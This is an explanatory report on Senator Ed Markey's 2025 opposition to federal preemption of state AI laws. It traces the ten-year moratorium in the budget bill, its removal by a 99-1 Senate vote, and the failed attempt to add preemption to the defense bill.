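# Senator Ed Markey's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025

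## What were Markey and the backers of preemption arguing about?

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. For artificial intelligence, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the idea "that Congress should override state-level laws with national-level standards". Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, first through a budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed, and in December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws instead. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, fought all three. Much of the argument was about an odd feature of the House's budget bill, which would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years without setting any national standard to replace them. Opponents and many supporters called this ban a moratorium, though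 some backers preferred "temporary pause".

The votes each attempt needed depended on the kind of bill that carried it. As The Texas Tribune explained in its coverage of the moratorium, the Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, enough for reconciliation but seven short of 60. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and any bill against Trump's own executive order would probably need those two-thirds majorities.

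### State AI laws in 2025

State legislatures introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites that figure as evidence of a "patchwork" of rules, but many of the bills placed no duty on any company. The largest group in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, 223 bills, concerned AI in the public sector. Counts of the laws that passed range from 20 to about 100, depending on what counts as an AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts only bills that could affect private-sector AI, and lists 210 in 42 states, of which 20 passed. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, found 73 new AI laws in 27 states, and an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures, quoted by PYMNTS, put the number at about 100.

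Backers of preemption attacked Colorado's law most. The May 2024 law requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with impact assessments and risk management policies, according to *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It had not taken effect when a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also from 2024, forbids the unauthorized use of a person's name, voice or likeness in AI-generated content, a particular concern for musicians. California's SB 53 followed in September 2025, after the fight over the budget bill had ended. It requires large AI developers to report details of their safety measures, MeriTalk reported.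 Republican states also passed AI laws. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in certain dealings with consumers, and Texas enacted a broad AI law in 2025.

### Markey's bill and his speech

Markey sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, which receives many of the Senate's AI bills, including his own AI Civil Rights Act. He first introduced that bill in September 2024, and it died in committee. He reintroduced it on December 2, 2025, while the defense bill was still under negotiation.

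The bill covers algorithms that make or contribute to important decisions about people, in fields such as hiring, housing, credit, health care and criminal justice. Under the House companion, archived in AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), companies could not offer or use such an algorithm in a way that discriminates or has a "disparate impact", meaning a worse effect on a protected group that the company cannot justify as necessary, or that a less harmful alternative would reduce. Before release, both the developer and the business deploying the algorithm would have to assess whether harm is plausible. If it is, they would have to hire an independent auditor, send the evaluation to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and publish a summary. The deploying business would check for harm again every year. The FTC would have two years to write rules that let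 people appeal to a human. The FTC, state attorneys general and private individuals could all sue, and an individual who won could collect triple damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These heavy duties affect how to read Markey's defense of the states. He wanted more federal regulation of AI, as he made plain on the Senate floor on June 3, 2025. The Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* entry credits the speech to Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, but its words match the remarks in the Office of Senator Edward Markey's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025).

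Markey complained that Republicans had no plan to regulate AI themselves, yet "want to block anyone else from acting as well". He compared AI with social media, where he said a decade of federal inaction had produced a privacy crisis and a mental health crisis among teenagers, and states had stepped in. He cited a letter against the moratorium from 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, and another from 40 state attorneys general. He said a blanket ban meant choosing "a sledgehammer over a scalpel". He promised to raise a point of order, a formal objection that the ban broke Senate rules. As an alternative, he said, "We could pass national legislation."

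Good evidence supports the sledgehammer charge. Haykel compared the moratorium's text with 16 enacted state laws and judged that it would likely void six of them, including Colorado's, and possibly eight more. Several of those eight concern social media feeds or personal data and were probably never targets. The moratorium might have voided the ELVIS Act because a court could treat the act either as an AI law or as an amendment to Tennessee's general law on publicity rights. Haykel's employer lobbied against the moratorium, but Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, a Republican, reached a similar view. He granted that overregulation and Chinese competition were real dangers but wrote that even the revised text of late June created "too much risk" for the ELVIS Act, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

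Markey's charge of federal inaction needs a qualification, because Congress had acted on a narrow harm. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had steered through Congress. The act makes it a federal crime to share non-consensual nude images, whether real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them. But Congress had set no general standard for AI, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that there was still none in December.

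Backers cited the same gap as a reason for the moratorium. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, said it would give Congress "the space to establish a rational, unified national framework", in a statement Cruz's staff included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. But the moratorium didn't require Congress to pass such a framework within the ten years. It would also have freed companies from the state laws that give them a reason to want a federal one, so Congress might well have taken longer to act.

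### One rulebook or fifty

The strongest case for preemption starts from how companies sell software. A developer releases one model to customers everywhere, so each state's rules add to the cost of a single national product, and the strictest state can end up setting policy for the rest. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, described "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" in an interview carried by Insurance Journal. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". An essay in Lawfare gave the example of New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, which would have required a yearly third-party inspection of large AI labs. If a handful of states copied it, labs would need different auditors in different states, each measuring different things. Fortune's pro-preemption commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups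 and helping China* (2026) gives an example from existing rules, a hiring tool that must satisfy California on record-keeping and bias testing, Colorado on impact assessments and New York City on independent audits.

Sacks has also said that state regimes are "often in contradiction with each other". These examples don't show that, because a company could comply with all three sets of hiring rules at once, although it would pay three times for overlapping work. Duplication is a real cost, but a weaker reason for preempting state law than outright conflict would be.

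Compliance costs should hurt startups most. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for small technology firms, called complying with many state regimes on a thin budget "a complete barrier to entry". Fortune's commentary adds that large companies can absorb the expense, so state rules end up protecting the firms they aim to restrain. This argument has some merit, particularly for laws like Colorado's that cover businesses using AI as well as those building it. It fits SB 53 poorly, since that law applies to large developers. The lobbying also casts doubt on the claim that state rules protect large companies. Insurance Journal named OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as leaders of the campaign that ended in Trump's order. The patchwork could burden large companies and still hurt startups more, but if it mainly benefited OpenAI and Google, they would have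 had little reason to spend months lobbying against it.

### What compliance costs

Few hard numbers exist on the cost of compliance. The most widely used is 17 percent, which Fortune presents as the amount compliance adds to the cost of an AI system. The App Association (2025), a trade group for small software firms, traces such a figure to an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22 percent of the total cost of building a regulated system. That study estimated the cost of complying with one European regime, but the patchwork argument depends on the added cost of complying with many regimes.

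Fortune's commentary also relies on the idea of a "compliance trap", in which regulatory costs use up a startup's money faster than revenue comes in. The example comes from the HKS Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back* and concerns PerceptIn, an autonomous-vehicle company that ran into trouble in China and Europe. In China, PerceptIn spent $25,000 a month on simulated road tests because there were no detailed testing standards, so this cost came from too little regulation. Yet Fortune's commentary contrasts China's coherent rules with America's.

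Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites the closest thing to American evidence, a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. Even if the projection is right, it measures the economic cost of one strict law. A federal copy of that law would end the patchwork but extend the cost to every state.

More careful advocates on the same side concede that the cost is uncertain. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the possible burden in the billions of dollars but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". The App Association's representative told S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain". A serious burden on small firms is plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

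### Interstate commerce and China

Sacks also made a constitutional argument. A company may develop a model in one state, train it in another and deliver it over national networks, which he called "clearly interstate commerce", the kind of activity the Constitution's framers meant Congress to regulate. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site, quoted his post at length. Congress's power to regulate this activity is hard to dispute, and Markey's own bill would regulate the same companies from Washington. But that power does not mean states must stay out while Congress does nothing. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* goes further than Sacks, arguing that congressional inaction does not entitle states to pass sweeping AI laws. Yet it also accepts that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders. A ban on cloning a singer's voice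 seems to do that, and a rule against discriminatory hiring software arguably does too. The interstate argument supports preempting state rules on how companies build models, but the moratorium covered far more than those rules.

The backers' most urgent argument was about China. Trump wrote that without a single standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Cruz said that losing would be "devastating for global values", in remarks that appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. Markey answered on principle, warning at the relaunch of his bill against "a reckless pursuit of technological superiority" that abandons American values, according to GovExec's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025). His answer didn't address whether differing state laws would help China catch up, but that claim has its own problems. Fortune's commentary acknowledges that Beijing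 is hardly a model of light-touch regulation, so the supposed Chinese advantage is uniformity alone. And the Information Technology Industry Council, while urging senators to keep Cruz's provision, said the United States "is winning the global AI race today", at a time when Colorado, Utah and Illinois had already passed AI laws. State rules might still slow American firms as they multiply, but none of the backers estimated by how much.

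### Would Markey accept any preemption?

Markey's June speech leaves open the possibility that he would accept preemption as part of a strong federal law. He objected to a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them, and he named national legislation as the way to avoid having states act alone. But his own bill expressly preserves companies' duties under state law, and Whitford (2025), in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch*, described it as "a floor for states to build on". In March 2026 Trump proposed a federal legislative framework that would override state AI laws, and Markey urged Congress to reject the "offensive proposal", according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey's *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order* (2026). Because he saw that framework as a favor to large technology companies, his opposition to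 it doesn't settle whether he would accept preemption in a federal law as strict as his own bill. The evidence so far suggests that he wants federal minimum standards that states can exceed.

Gabriel Weinberg shares that position. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he argues that independent legislatures working in parallel find ideas that a single regulator would miss, and that Congress should set a floor for risks such as national security. The weakness of a floor is that it adds federal rules while leaving the patchwork of state laws in place. Londono (2026) therefore insists, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute".

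The two sides also disagreed about what AI laws should require. Sacks called Colorado's discrimination law "probably the most excessive" in the country, and Trump's order objects that such a law may push AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Markey's bill would make a similar rule federal law.

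## How did the Senate remove the ten-year moratorium from the 2025 budget bill?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed its budget bill, which included the moratorium, by 215 votes to 214. The text from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help companies deploy it. The term "automated decision systems" extended the ban well beyond chatbots. A later Senate version defined them to include statistical modeling that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, which could cover many insurance and credit formulas.

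The House ban applied to every state, and no federal spending depended on it. This made it vulnerable to the Senate's Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions without a real budget effect out of reconciliation bills. The rule also covers provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to their policy purpose, according to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Any senator can enforce the rule by raising a point of order. The presiding officer then rules on it, normally on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan Senate official. If the officer upholds the objection, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule.

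On June 30, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon objected that an amendment on rural health funding violated a different section of the same budget law. The amendment's sponsor, Susan Collins of Maine, moved to waive the objection but got only 22 of the 60 votes she needed, so the amendment failed (Congressional Record, 2025).

Markey's June 3 threat to object was therefore serious. He called the ban "a policy change that has no impact on the federal budget", according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey, and the Center for American Progress also thought a standalone ban was unlikely to survive. Republicans would have needed votes from outside their party to waive the rule. But any other senator could have raised the same objection, and the problem was plain from the text. Markey had also threatened to object only if Republicans kept the House language, which they did not.

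### Cruz's rewrite

On June 5, Cruz's committee released its own version, which placed the moratorium in the law that created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). The program provides $42.45 billion in federal grants to states for internet access. The moratorium still lasted ten years, but the new version added $500 million to BEAD, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. States would now have to stop enforcing their AI laws as a condition of receiving broadband funds.

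The change was an attempt to comply with the Byrd Rule. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) explains that a policy can stay in a reconciliation bill if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. Congress could not use the budget bill simply to order states to stop enforcing their laws, but it could perhaps pay them to stop. The rewrite appeared two days after Markey's speech, but this doesn't show that he caused it, since Cruz had to get the provision past the parliamentarian anyway.

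The parliamentarian cleared the provision on the weekend of June 21. Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) reported that the cleared text called the ban a "temporary pause", though it would still last ten years. When the committee published the text on June 25, Cruz presented it as voluntary. Only a state that accepted some of the new $500 million would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text held all of BEAD "hostage".

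### $500 million or $42.45 billion

The new $500 million equaled about 1.2 percent of BEAD's existing $42.45 billion budget. If Cruz was right, a state could keep its AI laws by turning down its share of the new money, but if Cantwell was right, it could lose its entire broadband grant for keeping them.

Much of the dispute was about a clause on "deobligation", which means withdrawing the government's legal commitment to pay a grant. The federal government had already committed a sum of BEAD money to each state but had not yet paid most of it out. Under the June 25 text, the Commerce Department, which runs BEAD, could also deobligate a state's money if the state failed to comply with the pause.

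*The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) concluded that this power reached all $42.45 billion, because the clause covered "grant funds" without limiting their source or date. A state that accepted any of the new money and later broke the pause, even unintentionally, could lose its whole grant. A state that refused the new money would be safer, but the department could still withdraw its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and make the pause a condition when it committed the money again.

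In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell's staff interpreted the provision's block on payments under "this section" as applying to the entire BEAD law. No state had yet passed its money on to the companies that would build the networks, so under this reading every state would have to certify compliance before construction could start.

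The memo's example was Utah, which had a $317 million BEAD allocation and an AI disclosure law. On Cruz's reading, Utah could keep both and give up only its share of the new money, about $3.7 million if the department divided it in the same proportions as the old. On Cantwell's reading, the whole $317 million would be frozen until Utah agreed to stop enforcing its law.

Cruz's office denied that existing grants were at risk. "All BEAD funds have been obligated", a spokesperson told reporters, and the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition covered only the new money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). That did not answer the objection about deobligation, because the clause concerned money the government had already obligated. Cantwell's broadest claim, that the text bound every state, was less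 certain, and Bullock and Arnold read the payment restriction more narrowly than her staff did. But the risk to states that took the new money followed fairly directly from the wording.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made Cruz's position harder to defend by writing that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". A voluntary program could do that only if every state joined, and $500 million was a small incentive. The Center for American Progress inferred that the Commerce Department might use the existing grants to pressure states.

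The parliamentarian then reopened her review. According to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, Cantwell said on June 26 that Republicans had been told the night before to rewrite the provision, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican opponent of the moratorium, called the new review "unusual but wonderful". Cruz's spokesperson declined to discuss private consultations and accused Democrats of wishful thinking.

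Senate Democrats announced the parliamentarian's ruling the next day. The provision could stay in the bill if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*. Cruz kept his provision, but he had to write into the text the limit that he said was already there. The Center for American Progress judged that the version released on June 27 fixed nearly all the problems it had found involving existing BEAD money.

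Arnold and Bullock saw another Byrd Rule problem, on which the parliamentarian had apparently not ruled. The text barred states that took the money from enforcing their AI laws, and courts have let private companies rely on similar wording. An AI company could probably sue to block a state law, or cite the pause as a defense if the state sued first. A state's promise not to enforce its laws can be a condition of a grant, but a right for outside companies to sue is hard to describe as one. This gave opponents a possible point of order, which they never needed.

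### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

With the procedural question mostly settled, Cruz had to find votes. An amendment to strike the provision needed only a simple majority, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat supported it. Hawley, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had already declared their opposition to the provision. Blackburn was the most outspoken of the three, and her state's ELVIS Act was among the laws at risk.

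On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal. It cut the pause from ten years to five and added exemptions for state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, The Hill reported. The publicity rights exemption seemed to protect the ELVIS Act.

The text published in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* exempted "generally applicable" laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Critics said this condition undid the exemptions. A coalition of more than 130 organizations argued that many child safety laws respond to problems created by algorithms, and so burden AI systems by design. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*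 includes the coalition's statement among many others.

The Institute for Law and AI, where Bullock and Arnold work, argued that a comma in the exemption suggested the burden test applied to every kind of law listed there. The comma came between the last item, common law (the law that judges develop through their decisions), and the test. The ELVIS Act would probably fail the test because it almost exclusively targets AI. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labor unions, objected that the test could also stop people from using long-standing common law against AI companies, which made the compromise worse than the original in that respect.

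A court might have read the test less strictly, because the text named child safety and publicity laws as examples of what it protected, and a judge would hesitate to make those examples meaningless. But the wording gave companies a plausible argument against nearly any state law that mentioned AI, and litigation could have taken up much of the five years.

The compromise also left some states' existing BEAD funding at risk. The pause applied only to states that accepted the new money, but if one of them broke it, the Commerce Department could withdraw "grant funds," and the text didn't limit that penalty to the new money. Markey called the deal "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and said it still let the administration use broadband funding as a weapon. The text supports his claim for states that took the new money. Cantwell's warning that Lutnick could force states to "take this deal or lose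 all of their BEAD funding" went too far, because a state could avoid the penalty by declining the new money.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. Democrats and people on her own side objected to it. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* reports that Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, said he had called her about striking the moratorium, and that the conservative lawyer Mike Davis also campaigned against it. Blackburn said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", Axios reported, and her office confirmed that she now wanted the whole provision removed.

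### Amendment 2814

Markey had announced on June 10 that he would file an amendment against the moratorium. He and Cantwell filed one on June 30, before Blackburn left the deal. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, urged senators to vote for it that day in *Support Cantwell-Markey Amendment #2763 striking federal AI moratorium* (2025), but the Senate voted instead on a separate amendment from Blackburn, number 2814. Its operative text was "Strike section 40012."

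Early on July 1, Cruz brought up the compromise, Amendment 2602, then withdrew it. He told the Senate that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" and that it would have "passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He blamed China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and "radical left-wing groups", among others, but left out the many Republican state officials who had opposed him, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* noted. He then suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

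The Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1 in roll call vote 363. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the budget bill, cast the only vote against it. Later that day the Senate passed the bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House approved the Senate's version on July 3 and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

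The Senate struck a ten-year moratorium, although some sources describe it as a five-year one. MLex's *US Senators Cantwell, Markey issue amendment to strike state AI law pause* (2025) describes the target as a five-year limit, and Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) describes the cut to five years as a revision made before the removal. According to the Congressional Record, Amendment 2602 would have replaced section 40012 with the five-year text, but Cruz withdrew the amendment before any vote, so the section still held the earlier, ten-year version. The June 25 text set a ten-year period, the next rewrite dealt with funding, and on June 30 the AFL-CIO was still contrasting the compromise with "the 10 years proposed in the underlying bill."

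The ten-year provision the Senate removed was much weaker than the House's ban, because a state could have avoided it by refusing the bill's new funding. Amendment 2814 removed that funding too.

### Who led the opposition?

Markey and Cantwell both claimed a leading part in removing the moratorium. *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025) states that "for weeks, Senator Markey raised alarms" about the provision, and names Markey, Cantwell and Blackburn as the amendment's co-sponsors. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* (Senate Commerce Committee) has nearly the same paragraph with Cantwell's name in place of Markey's. It credits the amendment to Cantwell and Blackburn, and mentions Markey only for the June 30 filing.

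The formal record is closer to Cantwell's account. Blackburn offered Amendment 2814 "for herself and Ms. Cantwell", and the Congressional Record lists Amy Klobuchar, Lisa Murkowski and Andy Kim as senators who joined them. Markey's name is in neither place, though he may have signed on too late for that day's list. Outside accounts credited different senators. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) named Blackburn, Cantwell and Collins as sponsors but thanked Markey alongside them. Inside Privacy counted all four as sponsors. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Republican, credited Blackburn with "leading the charge", WPLN reported.

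Blackburn's decision mattered most on the final day, because Democrats could not win without Republicans, but it's less clear that she alone decided the outcome. Johnson, Hawley, Collins and Murkowski could have supplied the four votes needed without her. However, Hawley had said that a narrower provision might be more acceptable, and Collins and Murkowski's support for removing the provision became public only around the time the deal failed. If Blackburn had stood by the compromise, Cruz might well have kept enough Republicans to save it.

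Seventeen Republican governors asked the leaders of both chambers on June 27 to remove the moratorium, News From The States reported. They joined the state lawmakers and attorneys general whom Markey had cited weeks earlier, along with parents whose children had died after online harms. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for it, said she had changed her mind. The House had passed the bill by one vote and would have to vote again on the Senate's version, so Republican leaders had reason to worry about even a few defections.

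Markey opposed the moratorium early and consistently, and he helped write the Democrats' version of the amendment. The Byrd Rule objection he publicized forced Cruz to attach the ban to broadband grants, which gave states a financial reason to oppose Cruz. Markey may not have expected this effect. Axios judged that the tactic "backfired", as groups quickly warned that the full $42 billion was at risk. But the objection came from the rule itself, Cantwell led much of the argument over the money, and Markey had no Republican votes to deliver. He was one of several leaders of the campaign, and the decisive pressure on Republicans came from elsewhere.

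### Why the vote was 99–1

The lopsided vote exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, after remarking that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Republicans dropped the idea once it lacked the votes, according to *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*. By then, senators voting to keep the moratorium would have been defying governors and attorneys general in their home states for a provision that was certain to lose. The Senate never voted on the compromise, a five-year pause, so nobody knows how many senators would have accepted it.

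Some of the senators who supported removing the moratorium also favored preemption in another form. Cantwell said the result would let Congress work on "a new federal framework" for AI. Blackburn's objection to blocking the states applied only "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. On the Senate floor, she complained that the states had acted while Congress had failed to pass its own technology bills, including two of her priorities, the NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act.

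## Why was preemption left out of the 2025 defense bill?

In November 2025, backers of preemption tried again with the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which Congress had enacted for 64 fiscal years in a row. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), members often attach legislation from other committees to the NDAA, partly because it passes so reliably. A senator who disliked a moratorium on state AI laws might still vote for a defense bill that contained one.

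The House passed its version of the bill on September 10 and the Senate its own on October 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). The chambers then skipped the formal conference committee that traditionally reconciles the two versions, as they had in three of the previous four years. Instead, leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees negotiated the final text in private. Neither chamber's version contained preemption, as MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, so its backers had to get it added during those negotiations.

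Because the NDAA was not a reconciliation bill, backers no longer had to tie the moratorium to broadband grants to satisfy the Byrd Rule, as they had in the summer. But they would need 60 votes in the Senate instead of a simple majority.

Nobody published the text of the proposal. After the attempt failed, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that it was still unclear what the moratorium would have said. Insurance Journal described a provision that would have halted state efforts to hold companies responsible for harm from AI products, and added that some proposals in Congress would have replaced those efforts with narrow federal standards.

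Both sides therefore argued about a measure whose length and exemptions they didn't know. S&P Global (2025) reported an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The savings would come from cheaper procurement and higher tax revenue as AI raised productivity. But it was unclear whether the new pause would last ten years, and the revenue estimate relies on the disputed assumption that state laws would otherwise hold AI back.

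### From Scalise's plan to his retreat

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on November 17 that Republicans were "looking at" adding the moratorium to the NDAA (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI*). Trump endorsed the idea the next evening, writing, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (StateScoop, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Sacks led the push from the White House, and Cruz and Scalise circulated language to colleagues.

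Support for the moratorium was weak from the start. On November 20, a day after a draft of Trump's executive order leaked, Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban* found little enthusiasm for it among members of the defense committees. On December 1, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said the proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the next day that "both sides are kind of dug in".

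Later on December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though Republicans were still looking for another. PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) quotes him as saying that the NDAA is a bill "that you have to build a separate coalition on". MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text without preemption on the night of December 7. The House passed it 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18.

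### The Markey-Warren letter

Markey's main contribution was a November 20 letter to Senate Democrats, written with Elizabeth Warren, the other Massachusetts senator and a member of the Armed Services Committee. Markey and Warren (2025) asked their colleagues, who could refuse to pass the bill, to "stand united and commit to opposing the NDAA" if it included the moratorium. A day earlier, advocacy groups had written to the congressional leaders and heads of both Armed Services committees who were settling the text, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025).

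Congressional procedure left opponents of preemption few alternatives to asking Democrats to reject the whole defense bill. In July, opponents could remove the moratorium with an amendment that needed only a simple majority. The final NDAA, however, would reach the Senate as a finished agreement, and any change would send it back to the House. In practice, senators who wanted to stop one provision would probably have to vote against the entire bill.

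According to the letter, the moratorium "could block" state rules to protect children and teenagers online, combat deepfakes, slow increases in electricity prices, limit the environmental effects of data centers, prevent algorithmic discrimination and protect workers from dangerous workplace technology.

Laws against algorithmic discrimination are among the stronger examples, because they regulate AI systems directly and the House's budget provision would have covered many of them. A moratorium with similar wording might not have affected rules on a data center's electricity or water use, because those regulate a building or a utility. Trump had also promised that a federal standard could protect children, and Blackburn and Cruz had tried to exempt child safety laws in their June compromise. Without a text, Markey and Warren could not know whether the new proposal did the same.

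The letter appears to be the only formal step Markey took against preemption in the defense bill. His office's announcement of it, *Senators Markey, Warren Urge Democratic Colleagues to Stand Firm Against Big Tech* (2025), mentions no amendment, and there is no sign that he promised or filed one to the NDAA. The amendment he filed in December was to an appropriations package and concerned Trump's executive order, according to his office's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order Blocking State AI* (2025). An amendment to the NDAA would have had little purpose, because the Senate had finished amending its own version in October and the final text contained no moratorium to strike.

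### Did Democrats have "direct control"?

Markey and Warren told their colleagues that Democrats had "direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law". The Senate vote count supports this claim. Even if all 53 Republicans voted to end debate, they needed seven more votes. The Democratic side had 47 members, including two independents, so it could still block the bill if six of them voted with Republicans.

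Using that power would have been harder than it looks from the numbers. On December 15, the Senate voted 76–20 to end debate on the final bill. The Senate Press Gallery's *Monday, December 15, 2025* (2025) names the 20 senators who voted no, and 17 of them came from the Democratic side, including Markey, Warren and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. To block the bill against a united Republican party, they would have needed 24 more votes. Two days later, 27 Democrats and one independent voted to pass it, according to Congress Docket's *Motion to Concur in the House Amendment to S. 1071* (2025).

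Those votes show that the threat depended on senators who otherwise supported the bill, though not what Democrats would have done if it had contained preemption. Every Democrat present in July had voted to strike the moratorium, but that vote did not require them to oppose military policy.

Republican leaders could not count on all 53 of their own members either. Mike Lee of Utah and Rand Paul of Kentucky voted against ending debate even without preemption in the bill. If they had also voted no with preemption included, leaders would have needed nine votes from the Democratic caucus. Cruz voted no too, though he might have supported a bill that included preemption, which he had sought all year.

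Schatz threatened to block the provision before Markey did. On November 17, the day Scalise's plan became public, he called it "a poison pill" and wrote that "we will block it". He was a credible voice because he sat on the Commerce Committee and had influence on technology policy, but neither he nor Markey could guarantee 41 votes. He also left room for a different deal. On November 20, he told reporters that "it would be one thing if we were to establish a federal standard" that preempted the states, but this proposal would stop the states while Congress decided what to do.

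A bill with substantial federal rules might therefore have attracted some Democrats. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that Scalise and Cruz were probably open to negotiation but united their opponents by starting without a meaningful federal standard. This seems right about the politics, but the talks were secret, so it is hard to know what Scalise and Cruz would have conceded.

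Democrats may not have needed 41 guaranteed votes for their threat to work. Everett (2025) reported in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that congressional leaders would not let the dispute sink the defense bill. Backers of preemption had chosen the NDAA because Congress would not want to reject it, but their own leaders were reluctant to risk the bill over AI for the same reason.

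### Resistance on the defense committees

Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, helped negotiate the final text and opposed adding preemption. "I'm going to be opposed to that," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. He said negotiators add outside measures to the NDAA when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree", and he understood that they did not.

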